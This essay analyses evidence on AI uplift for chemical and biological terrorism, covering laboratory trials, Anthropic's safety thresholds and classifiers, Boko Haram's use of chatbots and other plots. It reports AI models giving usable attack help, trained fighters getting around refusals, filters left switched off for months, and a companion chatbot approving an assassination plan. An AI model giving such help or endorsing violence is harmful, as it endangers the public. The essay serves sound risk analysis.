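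The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and did significantly better than six people with only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete plan, and the best plan written with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures. The model alone averaged 4.0, so the biologists seem to have added little to it, much as in Zhang's study.

People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5. The older model was probably not better. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with about ten people in each group, chance could account for much of the difference.

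In June 2026 Anthropic reported a trial on chemical weapons in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three used only the internet, and outside specialists graded the results. Anthropic found a significant benefit over the internet group and described the overall uplift as moderate. The plans were plausible on paper but faced practical obstacles that the model could not resolve. The model also made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as ones it had found in a source.

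Three people are too few for a reliable comparison, since one unusually strong or weak chemist could change the result. Everyone in the trial also had advanced training in chemistry, so the trial provides little evidence about novices. This gap matters because most of the events in START's data are chemical, and many of the people behind them had no such training.

The same card describes five teams that used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Each had a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps, and people can misjudge how much a tool has helped them.

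In another exercise, the task was to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams led by general biologists outperformed all three led by plant disease specialists, which suggests that the model made up for missing expertise. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. Every team had AI, so these exercises tested whether generalists using AI can match specialists using it, but not how much it helped either group.

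### The two thresholds

Anthropic uses such results to decide which safeguards a model needs under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that the company first published in 2023. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential.
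- The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The users in question are more capable, for example a team with some money and expert support.

Anthropic applies the lower threshold as a precaution. In 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous uplift, and it released the model under stricter safeguards, according to a summary of the model's *System card*. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise treats that model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

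Hong's participants were close to the people the lower threshold describes, and Opus 4 was one of the models they used. They gained no significant advantage in finishing the core tasks. The precaution can still be reasonable, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of finishing, and newer models are more capable. But a model can be "treated as" CB-1 without a finding that novices can make weapons with it.

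The higher threshold was originally whether a model could "significantly help" a capable team. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that many models already met the literal wording by making researchers more productive. In May it narrowed the test to whether a model can substitute for scarce, world-leading expertise. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called this a weakening of the policy in *Claude Opus 4.8*, his review of the system card, and objected that the card presented it as a clarification. The old wording was probably too broad to be useful, but the new test is harder to meet, and Anthropic adopted it when its models were already approaching the old one.

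In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a test in which teams used the model to write research proposals. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no proposal scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was still wrong about which ideas were new and which details mattered.

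Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability. He also wants Anthropic to say what result would have triggered the threshold. Expert opinion is an uncertain guide here. Of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1's help on a scale of 0 to 4, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assesses the public evidence for Anthropic's decision on that model and notes its dependence on labour-intensive tests run by people.

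### Safeguards

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, automated filters that check conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but strengthened the classifiers anyway because it thought the model might replace world-class experts in a few areas. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, argues that such decisions need their own warning levels, tied to the particular obstacles a model removes.

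When a filter flags a question to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happens in under 5 percent of sessions and that some of the flagged requests would be harmless. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions, through a verification programme described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

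Filters that catch more of the dangerous requests usually block more legitimate ones too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce false alarms. It kept restrictions on work that has both peaceful and harmful uses, including virology and toxicology.

Filters also work only when they are switched on. Later that month, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company had disclosed that the filters were off for these chats for 11 months. It is not clear from the total how many of the chats involved anything dangerous. Anthropic downgraded its February assessment of its own safeguards.

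A developer can filter requests only to the models it controls. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of specialised AI tools for biology in which 61.5 percent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, so anyone can run them without a company checking the requests. Most of these tools probably require more biological knowledge than a chatbot does, which makes them more useful to a trained insider than to a novice.

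## How terrorists have used AI so far

Trials with volunteers can measure how much AI helps people, but not whether violent groups use it or what they ask it for. The most detailed evidence on those questions comes from Nigeria. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, who studies technology and terrorism at the University of Cambridge, published a report on the use of AI by Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian government since 2009. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

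Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. According to ADF Magazine, they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. She had studied the group for almost a decade, but *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) quotes her as saying that it still took a lot of trust-building to get people to talk.

### Boko Haram's AI teams

Former members of both of Boko Haram's rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and JAS, said that jihadists from outside the movement had taught selected commanders to use chatbots. ISWAP belongs to the Islamic State's international network. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes training sessions for ISWAP between 2023 and 2025, one for 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. The trainers provided laptops and helped set up accounts.

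Both factions formed specialist teams of five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the AI tools themselves. They passed their questions to a commander or a team member, who put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI or DeepSeek and sent back the answers. Because the skill belongs to a team, a faction can keep it when one member dies or defects.

The teams asked about captured weapons that nobody knew how to use or maintain, about explosives, and about tactics before, during and after an attack. One former fighter recalled an operation in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said the group had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. An experienced officer could have given the same advice, but the group may not have had one.

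ISWAP fighters used AI to learn how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around army bases, after seeing motorcycles jump in a film. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. "The next time we attacked, we could jump", a former member told Juelich, as quoted in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. A chatbot could explain the jump, but the fighters still had to practise it. A group that accepts such losses can practise in ways that no trial would allow, so the volunteers in Hong's laboratory may be a poor guide to how long it would keep trying.

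The chatbots sometimes refused requests about explosives or attack planning. Former members described the refusals as manageable for people with enough training. Most of this use took place in 2023 and 2024. AI companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since then, but Juelich did not test the newer ones.

### What members said about mass-casualty weapons

The interviewees described only conventional uses of AI by Boko Haram. But Juelich writes, in a passage The Decoder quotes, that "some said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons", and she treats this as a warning that terrorists may seek AI's help with chemical and biological weapons. HSToday reports the same finding as some former members expressing openness to such weapons. A group having considered a weapon is different from a former member being open to it, and neither amounts to a plot, or even to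 a proto-plot in START's sense.

ADF Magazine says that neither faction has been able to acquire CBRN weapons. It is unclear how hard either has tried.

The foreign training is a better reason for concern than these remarks. The Islamic State, which once made mustard gas in Mosul, is now teaching its affiliates to use AI, and it could pass on chemical expertise through the same contacts. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists the transfer of skills out of conflict zones as one of three ways wars could increase the risk of catastrophic terrorism. But so far the Islamic State has exported very little of its chemical expertise.

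*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* also repeats Jenkins's old point that a group can lose its local support through mass killing. Boko Haram is hard to reconcile with this argument, because it has massacred the people around Lake Chad for years while depending on them for food and fighters.

### How strong the testimony is

Several things make the interviews credible. Members of two factions that fight each other gave similar accounts of training, specialist teams and restricted access. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026, so most interviewees were describing events one to three years old. The Aum members whom Danzig interviewed were recalling much older events. Some details, such as the deaths in motorcycle training, also reflect badly on the group.

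But 27 people are a small and unusual sample. Commanders and technical specialists were more likely than other members to have seen AI in use, so their accounts may exaggerate its role in the movement. Former members may also have reasons to impress an interviewer, or to credit a machine with ideas that came from a person. The companies' records could confirm some of the accounts, but those records are not public.

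The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison showing what AI added. A former member said AI had helped the group make more powerful bombs, and he may be right, but ISWAP received AI at about the same time as foreign trainers, laptops and secure internet connections, from a network that has long passed on weapons skills and knowledge of drones. The trainers could have taught bomb-making directly. Even a careful count of Boko Haram's attacks before and after 2023 could not separate the effect of the chatbots from that of the trainers.

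HSToday notes that the study neither measures how much AI improved the group's capabilities nor claims that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. A stronger-sounding passage in the report says that several improvements together allowed complex operations, such as drone attacks on several sites at once, that "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone" (quoted by ASIS International). But this passage compares several uses of AI with one use, so it doesn't show what the group could have done without AI.

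Nobody has measured Boko Haram's uplift in the sense used in the controlled trials, although ASIS International calls the results "uplift". Juelich offers a plausible account of where it might come from. Jihadists already had the internet and experienced commanders, she told AFP, but a chatbot also gives them step-by-step instructions and lets them ask about their own problem. Her study is good evidence that a major insurgent group has adopted AI and values it, but weak evidence of how much the group has gained.

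Some later summaries make stronger claims than the interviewees did. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, says the study shows how easily terrorist groups can bypass "all guardrails". The interviewees said that trained specialists could often bypass guardrails, mostly with the models of 2023 and 2024.

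### Plots outside Nigeria

In an analysis published in October 2026, ICCT identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI, and examined twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. It left out the many extremists who use AI only for propaganda. In one recent case, police arrested a teenager in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager used AI in the potential planning, but have released few details.

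ICCT counted plots of every kind, so its total doesn't show how many were CBRN plots. START's data can't yet provide that number, because they end in June 2024, before the first of ICCT's cases.

The best-known attacks in which AI played some part were conventional. Law enforcement described the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case in which someone used ChatGPT to help build a bomb, and a school shooter in Canada allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February 2026 (Breaking Defense, 2026). Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025 (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*).

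It is often unclear whether the chatbot made any difference in such cases. The Las Vegas bomber was a serving soldier in the US Army's Special Forces, and probably knew more about explosives than most people before he used ChatGPT. To show that AI mattered, an investigator would need to find something the attacker could not have done or learned without it, but court papers and press reports more often show only that the attacker asked a chatbot questions.

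The rise in AI-related plots is also hard to interpret. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarises research by Broekaert and Webber, who found a significant increase during 2025 in plots involving commercial AI tools. Plotters used them to learn faster, to picture how an attack might unfold and to get interactive guidance. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more plotters will too, and police who seize a phone now know to look for the conversations. The number of AI-related plots could therefore rise steeply even if the total number of plots stayed the same and AI did not help the plotters. A rise in the total, or in the share of plots that succeed, would be better evidence that AI is having an effect.

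Tests of AI models show that dangerous help is available. According to DW, Tech Against Terrorism reported in July 2026 that 27 models gave usable information in response to 32 percent of more than 2,300 requests. The New York Times, quoted on the link blog skybrian, reported that the models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports a newer result, from October, in which three in five models failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test.

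In November the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. The scenarios Juelich names in summarising the findings were conventional: mass-casualty bombings in American cities and strikes on the electricity grid.

### How chatbots can expose a plotter

A person who plans a crime with a commercial chatbot leaves a written record with a company that may read it, which can lead to an arrest. *FBI emite alerta e Polícia Civil prende pai* (Bezerra, 2026) reported in June 2026 that police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo had arrested a man on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. The police acted on an FBI alert based on his conversations with ChatGPT. The FBI had learned of the conversations from OpenAI, according to *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (Manşet Haber, 2026).

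Whether the alleged plan involved a toxin is unconfirmed. The word "ricin" appears in the web address of an August report in a Croatian newspaper, *ChatGPT spriječio ubojstvo dječaka (8), uzbuna stigla do FBI-ja, uhićen 36-godišnji poljoprivrednik* (Barić, 2026), but that alone is too little to classify the case as a toxin plot. Even if ricin was involved, START would presumably treat the case as criminal, because the alleged target was the man's own child and there is no sign of an ideological motive.

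The man was released after 54 days in custody because the investigation was delayed, so his release doesn't settle whether the allegation was true. The case shows that an alert is useful only if the police can follow it up in time. Teletica's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), a BBC Mundo story, raises the question of what should happen when a chatbot detects a possible threat before anyone has committed a crime. People write to chatbots about things they will never do, so an alert can lead police to detain an innocent person.

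OpenAI has also alerted the Brazilian authorities to threats against President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Jornal 24 Horas' *OpenAI alerta a PF sobre homem que planejou assassinar Lula* (2026) reports that at least two men had told ChatGPT they wanted to attack or kill him. One shared Nazi symbols and talked about using a precision rifle. In early October the federal police sent OpenAI's documents to the justice ministry, which had to decide whether to open two inquiries, according to Jornal de Brasília's *OpenAI alerta PF sobre ameaças de morte a Lula no ChatGPT* (2026).

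OpenAI said that it notifies the authorities when conversations indicate an "imminent and concrete" risk of harm to others. This standard works when someone names a victim and a rifle, but it works less well for the early stages of a CBRN plot, which may take months or years and begin with questions that a student or a farmer might also ask. A company that waited for an imminent threat could miss most of that period, but if it passed on every question about toxins, it would overwhelm the police with reports about innocent people.

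Detecting and stopping a chatbot user also depends on who they are, where they are and which model they use. The suspect in Espírito Santo lived where police could arrest him. OpenAI can close an ISWAP team's account, but no one can easily arrest a commander in territory the group controls. Some models can be downloaded for free and run on a private computer, in which case no company has a record of the conversation.

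A company may see only part of a plot. Rebecca Hersman, a national security specialist, told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the critical information is scattered. Companies notice suspicious users, intelligence agencies hold secret reports, and researchers such as Juelich collect testimony. Hersman has proposed a centre where officials with security clearance and company representatives could combine this information. Such a centre could matter more for CBRN plots than for most other plots, because a question about chemistry may mean little until someone connects it with a purchase or a known extremist.

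The risk of exposure may deter some plotters from using chatbots at all. No one can say how many, because those who avoid chatbots leave no conversations to find.

### The sceptical case

In May 2026, two months before Juelich's report, three researchers at Coventry University in England argued that specialists were exaggerating the danger from generative AI. They accepted that terrorists were using it and would use it more, but found little evidence that it had changed the nature of terrorism or greatly increased what terrorists could do.

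Their argument starts from the premise that terrorists tend to prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and are seldom the first to master an advanced technology, except in communications. In the 2000s, governments warned of weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism while attackers were discovering how much harm they could do with knives and vehicles. The three researchers point out that nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, similarly calls the subject "a history of hype", though his subtitle also mentions a possible dystopian future.

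On this view, a chatbot mostly saves time. It can write propaganda quickly and gather information about a target, but plotters could already do both with a computer and an internet connection. It also produces false information, a serious drawback for anyone relying on it for a dangerous task. Chemical, biological and radiological weapons would still require a great deal of skill, and al-Qaeda invested in them without ever developing a working capability.

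*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, also predicts that terrorists will stay with familiar methods. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of attacks in the past decade, and few groups have elite scientists or engineers who could get the most out of advanced AI.

The sceptics also think exaggerating the threat does harm. Money and attention spent on a hypothetical catastrophe can't be spent on preventing more likely attacks, and fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq.

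### What Juelich's findings change

Juelich's interviews contradict the sceptics' account of how much terrorists were using AI. The Coventry researchers thought that uptake had been limited, possibly because groups did not need AI for their operations, feared surveillance, or risked losing legitimacy with their followers by relying on it. They expected the loss of legitimacy to be especially serious for jihadists, who value religious authority and were unlikely to see an algorithm as a source of it.

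None of these reasons stopped Boko Haram. Its commanders found operational uses for chatbots and managed the security risk by restricting access. They also saw no conflict with their faith. "God has helped us, and so will AI", one former commander told Juelich. The researchers had also noted that few people have internet access in some of the countries that suffer most from terrorism, such as Chad, where only 13 percent do. But ISWAP, which operates around Lake Chad, got its connections and laptops from abroad.

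Evidence from one movement does not show that jihadists everywhere have done the same. Juelich thinks the Islamic State has probably given similar training to other affiliates, because it spreads technical skills across its network. This is a reasonable inference, but her interviews covered only Nigeria.

Much of the sceptics' theory still holds. It predicts that terrorists will adopt tools that are cheap, easy to use and good for many purposes, as chatbots are. Boko Haram used them to improve the guns, bombs and raids it already relied on. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that the public discussion of chemical and biological weapons overlooks how extremist groups actually use AI, which is as an "operational assistant". But the sceptics want governments to worry less about AI, whereas she wants governments and companies to worry about its ordinary uses now.

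The remaining disagreement is about whether greater efficiency can amount to a new ability. A chatbot may only save time for a group that already has a skilled bomb-maker. But if the chatbot's advice is good enough to replace a skilled bomb-maker, a group without one can do something it could not do before, even though other terrorists have done it for decades. Juelich's interviewees described gains that could fit either case, and without a comparison nobody can tell which was more common.

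On CBRN weapons, the evidence from Boko Haram partly supports the sceptics. Its teams had paid subscriptions, foreign trainers and members who were open to mass-casualty weapons, but by these accounts they used AI to fight better with conventional weapons. An assistant that makes bombs and raids more effective also gives a group less reason to spend years on a weapon that may not work. But most of these former members had left by the end of 2024, so their choices are weak evidence of what a group would do with the models available now.

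## What the record implies for AI-assisted attacks

Boko Haram has used chatbots to help it fight with guns and bombs, but this is weak evidence about CBRN weapons. Estimates of the risk of AI-assisted CBRN attacks therefore still depend mainly on the record of attacks since 1990, from which people have drawn two very different conclusions.

One reading of the record is that three decades of failure show a low risk, which better information will not change much. Olvera comes close to this view in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. She interviewed biosecurity professionals with long laboratory experience and concluded that biological weapons are rare partly because they are hard to make and partly because they are bad weapons. Nobody can aim a virus or control when it spreads, and a group that vaccinated its own people first would give away its plan. She thinks near-term AI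 may change this less than many people expect.

The other conclusion is that the world has been fairly safe because few people have both the skill to make these weapons and the motive to use them, and that AI could make that combination more common. Karnofsky (2024) makes this argument in an appendix to *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper on how AI developers should prepare for dangerous capabilities. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

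### The argument from failure

The reassuring argument has three premises:

1. Non-state actors have killed few people with CBRN weapons, even when they tried to kill many.
2. What stopped them was mostly something other than a lack of information.
3. Information is most of what AI can give a plotter.

The record supports the claim about deaths. But only a few groups, chiefly Aum, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, made a sustained effort to kill on a large scale with these weapons, so "three decades of failure" describes about three big programmes and many small plots. Even so, the claim has been a better guide than alarm. After 11 September, for example, Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. Al-Qaeda never carried out a large attack with such weapons, and an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center suggests that officials who knew Aum's history might have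 doubted al-Qaeda's ability to do so.

The claim about obstacles holds for nuclear weapons, where plotters lacked the material, and for common industrial chemicals, where few people had the motive. It is doubtful for biological weapons and nerve agents. The European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (2024), a commentary by Nicolò Miotto, attributes the low casualties of past attacks mainly to a lack of expertise. If he is right, past failure is a reason to worry about a tool that supplies expertise. He cites a 2018 plot in Cologne in which, by his account, people with no prior expertise produced ricin with the help of online tutorials. However, ricin is much easier to produce than a living organism, and police stopped the plot.

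Defenders of the argument reply that plotters lacked tacit knowledge, which no tutorial conveys. Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complicated chemistry and built a bomb. They warn that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Their example shows that a determined amateur can learn more alone than experts tend to assume, but he was making an explosive, not growing a virus. Hong's laboratory trial is more relevant and gives each side some support, since many novices learned to grow cells without a teacher but very few finished the core tasks.

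The claim about what AI supplies is becoming less accurate, because a chatbot can at least try to work out from a photograph why an experiment failed, which a manual cannot do. Chan and colleagues describe an AI system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments, and another that directed a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do by hand. These experiments took place in well-equipped laboratories, which terrorists would rarely have, so they are better evidence of how AI is developing than of what a terrorist could do with it now.

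Past failures are therefore good evidence that the risk was low with the attackers and tools of the time. They are much weaker evidence about AI-assisted attacks, because for some weapons the attackers failed at least partly for lack of knowledge. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists similarly describes bioterrorism as extremely rare but says this is not a reason to ignore AI.

### The overlap argument

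Karnofsky's argument has four premises:

1. Someone with the right expertise could make certain catastrophic weapons on a modest budget, without materials that are especially hard to get.
2. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still also want to use it.
3. An expert could guide a novice through the work from a distance.
4. A future AI model could do what that expert does.

The claim about cheap catastrophic weapons has the least support in the record, because nobody has made such a weapon. Karnofsky imagines an attacker with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Aum had far more money and several years, but its biological weapons hurt nobody. The anthrax letters killed people, but if the FBI is right, their sender worked in a government laboratory. Karnofsky accepts that controls on materials, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, might stop even a plotter with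 excellent advice.

Most of the record fits the claim that few people have both the skill and the motive for such attacks. Binder found that most perpetrators had little technical ability. David Manheim, who heads a non-profit working on long-term risks, makes the same point about overlap in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* and adds that most people have no wish to commit terrorism. But a lack of overlap can't fully explain the low death tolls, because some groups had both skill and motive and still did not cause mass death. Aum had trained chemists who shared its beliefs, and the Islamic State had specialists and a city to work in.

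There is little evidence on whether an expert can guide a novice from a distance. The closest historical case is the Sydney cell, whose controller was in Syria, but police arrested the brothers before they had much time to try. In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that researchers were running experiments in which human experts advised novices by chat, though the details were not public.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed testing the claim about AI itself with a trial much like Hong's, in which models from mid-2025 did not make novices significantly more likely to finish. That result doesn't refute Karnofsky, who was writing about future models, but his most important premise was still unproven for the models of 2025. He also acknowledged that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of the threats he was describing.

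### Attempts, successes and deaths

A simple model makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about:

Expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per successful attack

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* uses the same three terms for catastrophic terrorism. Because the terms are multiplied together, expected deaths would be about 3.4 times as high if AI raised each term by 50%.

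The effect of AI would probably vary by type of attacker. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and help with problems, but to still be held back by their limited skill and the physical work. AI could lead lone actors to make more attempts by making a plan look feasible, and could also raise their chance of success somewhat. People with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask precise questions and check the answers.

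Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they are better able to turn information into a working weapon. AI could raise both their chance of success and the number of people they kill. Insiders already have access and often skill, and Chan and colleagues note that they can bypass many of the checks meant to stop misuse. AI would mostly save them time or help them outside their own speciality. It would raise an insider's chance of success by a smaller proportion than a novice's, but from a much higher base. Raising an insider's chance from 20 to 25 percent, for example, would add more risk per attempt than raising a novice's from 0.1 to 0.5 percent.

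To succeed, an attacker also has to avoid arrest. Plotters often expose themselves by searching online or asking strangers for help. Miotto thinks chatbots could reduce their need to ask other people, which would leave the police fewer people to watch or recruit as informants. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* similarly argues that AI combines the flexibility of a human adviser with the secrecy of working alone. The secrecy is greatest for people who run a model on their own computers.

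The effect also depends on the weapon. Miotto expects language models to help more with chemical and biological weapons than with nuclear or radiological ones. The table extends this judgement using the barriers that hindered past attackers.

| Weapon | Terms AI could raise most | What would still limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Common industrial chemicals | Attempts, slightly | Few people want to use them, and gas thins out as it spreads |
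| Nerve agents | Chance of success | Materials, a place to work and practical skill |
| Toxins | Attempts and chance of success | They do not pass from person to person |
| Living organisms | Chance of success, and deaths per success if the disease is contagious | Laboratory skill and access to materials |
| Radiological | None by much | Little interest, and few immediate deaths from radiation |
| Nuclear | None by much | Governments guard the essential material |

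Contagious organisms are the only weapons for which AI might raise one of the terms and an attack could kill millions. They account for most of the concern about AI, although most recorded attacks used chemicals.

### A worked example

START's data show 546 known deaths over 35 years, or about 16 a year. If AI multiplied every attacker's chance of success by 1.4, Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical laboratory task, and changed nothing else, the expected toll would rise to about 22 a year, or six more deaths worldwide. Using the low and high ends of their interval instead, the toll would be 12 or 41 a year.

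These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. The factor of 1.4 comes from novices working on laboratory biology, while chemical weapons caused nearly all of the deaths, many of them in wars. The calculation also assumes that every attacker uses AI and that the number of attempts stays the same. A real attack involves several steps, so small gains at each one might multiply, but there was no sign of this in Hong's trial. In the same statistical model, the estimated gain for completing all three core tasks was a factor of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), slightly less than for a single typical task.

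A larger problem is that an average of past attacks leaves out the event people fear most, an attack larger than any in the record. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that killed a million people, that risk alone would amount to 1,000 expected deaths a year, more than 60 times the recorded average. There would still be a 97 percent chance of no such attack in 35 years. If AI multiplied the yearly chance by 1.4, it would add 400 expected deaths a year, whereas the same increase applied to everything in START's record would add six.

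*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that some teams write detailed scenarios of catastrophes that have not happened, while separate teams of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already does something similar for terrorism insurance. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary dirty bomb in Atlanta. This method can reveal dangers that a database omits, but the underwriters still have little evidence for judging how likely each scenario is.

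Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard insurance model that separates how often losses occur from how large they are. The simplest version assumes the two are independent. AI could make that assumption false, because a tool that brings in new attackers also changes the average attacker's skill.

### What zero can prove

CBRN agents are known to have killed fewer than 1,000 people in all recorded attacks combined, so no single attack is known to have killed that many. For biological weapons, the evidence consists of 28 attacks.

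Suppose each biological attack had the same independent chance, p, of killing at least 1,000 people. The chance that none of 28 attacks would do so is (1 − p)²⁸, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 10 percent. The "rule of three", a common shortcut that divides three by the number of trials, gives 3/28, or about 11 percent. The 95 percent upper bound on p is therefore roughly one in nine. At that upper bound and the rate of attacks START has recorded, a biological attack would kill at least 1,000 people about once every 12 years.

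Few specialists would put the risk that high, and the details of the cases give good reasons for a lower figure, including how badly most of the attackers did. The count of zero does not justify a lower figure by itself. It is more informative for chemical weapons, where 237 attacks without such an event give an upper bound of about 1.3 percent.

The bound is even looser for contagious diseases, because many of the 28 attacks used toxins, and anthrax rarely passes between people. If, say, only five of the attacks had used a contagious organism, the upper bound for that group would be about 45 percent per attack.

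Even these wide limits are valid only if each attack was a separate test. Aum's repeated releases were closer to one test than to several, because its material was probably harmless every time. Counting them separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The calculation also assumes that future attackers will resemble past ones, which is the point in dispute. If AI makes attackers more capable, a limit calculated from people who worked without it does not apply to them. AI might instead encourage many incompetent people to try, in which case the average attack would become less dangerous even as the number of attacks rose.

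### Would easier weapons attract more attempts?

Drones are an example of a cheap, usable weapon that spread quickly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Al-Zawahiri's memo about the weapons his enemies called easy to make is evidence that CBRN weapons can also attract terrorists when they seem easy to make. But cartels had an immediate use for drones against rivals and the police, and few groups have a comparable use for a disease that might infect their own members.

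Attacks with industrial chemicals are rare, which is also evidence against ease alone making people want to attack. Ease probably matters most to people who already want to kill and are choosing a method.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is less reassured by the small number of would-be attackers. In an essay that Transformer quotes, he warns that powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people" and that if there were an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it. His reasoning is sound if such a way exists, because one success would be catastrophic even if few people wanted to try. But it does not show that AI will make the weapon easy to produce.

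AI might also draw plotters away from weapons that work. Some plotters in Binder's data gave up a CBRN weapon for a conventional one, and a chatbot's confident answers could push people the other way, from a bomb they could build to a pathogen they could not. For most plotters, that switch would save lives. If a bomb plot would kill five people on average, switching to a biological plot that is certain to fail saves those five lives. But a biological plot with a one-in-200,000 chance of killing a million people has the same expected toll as the bomb. Such switches could therefore reduce deaths in nearly every year and still raise the expected toll over the long run.

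We have less evidence on whether chatbots strengthen the wish to harm. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin, and it responded with approval. Chail was mentally ill and had formed his plan before he began talking to the chatbot, so it may have strengthened his resolve without creating it. One attempted killing with a crossbow is also weak evidence about CBRN attacks. Uplift trials can't settle the question because the researchers choose the task and the participants have no wish to hurt anyone.

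### What forecasters estimate

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimate was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The best models now score far above individual virologists on one test of such problems, so models may already meet part of that condition.

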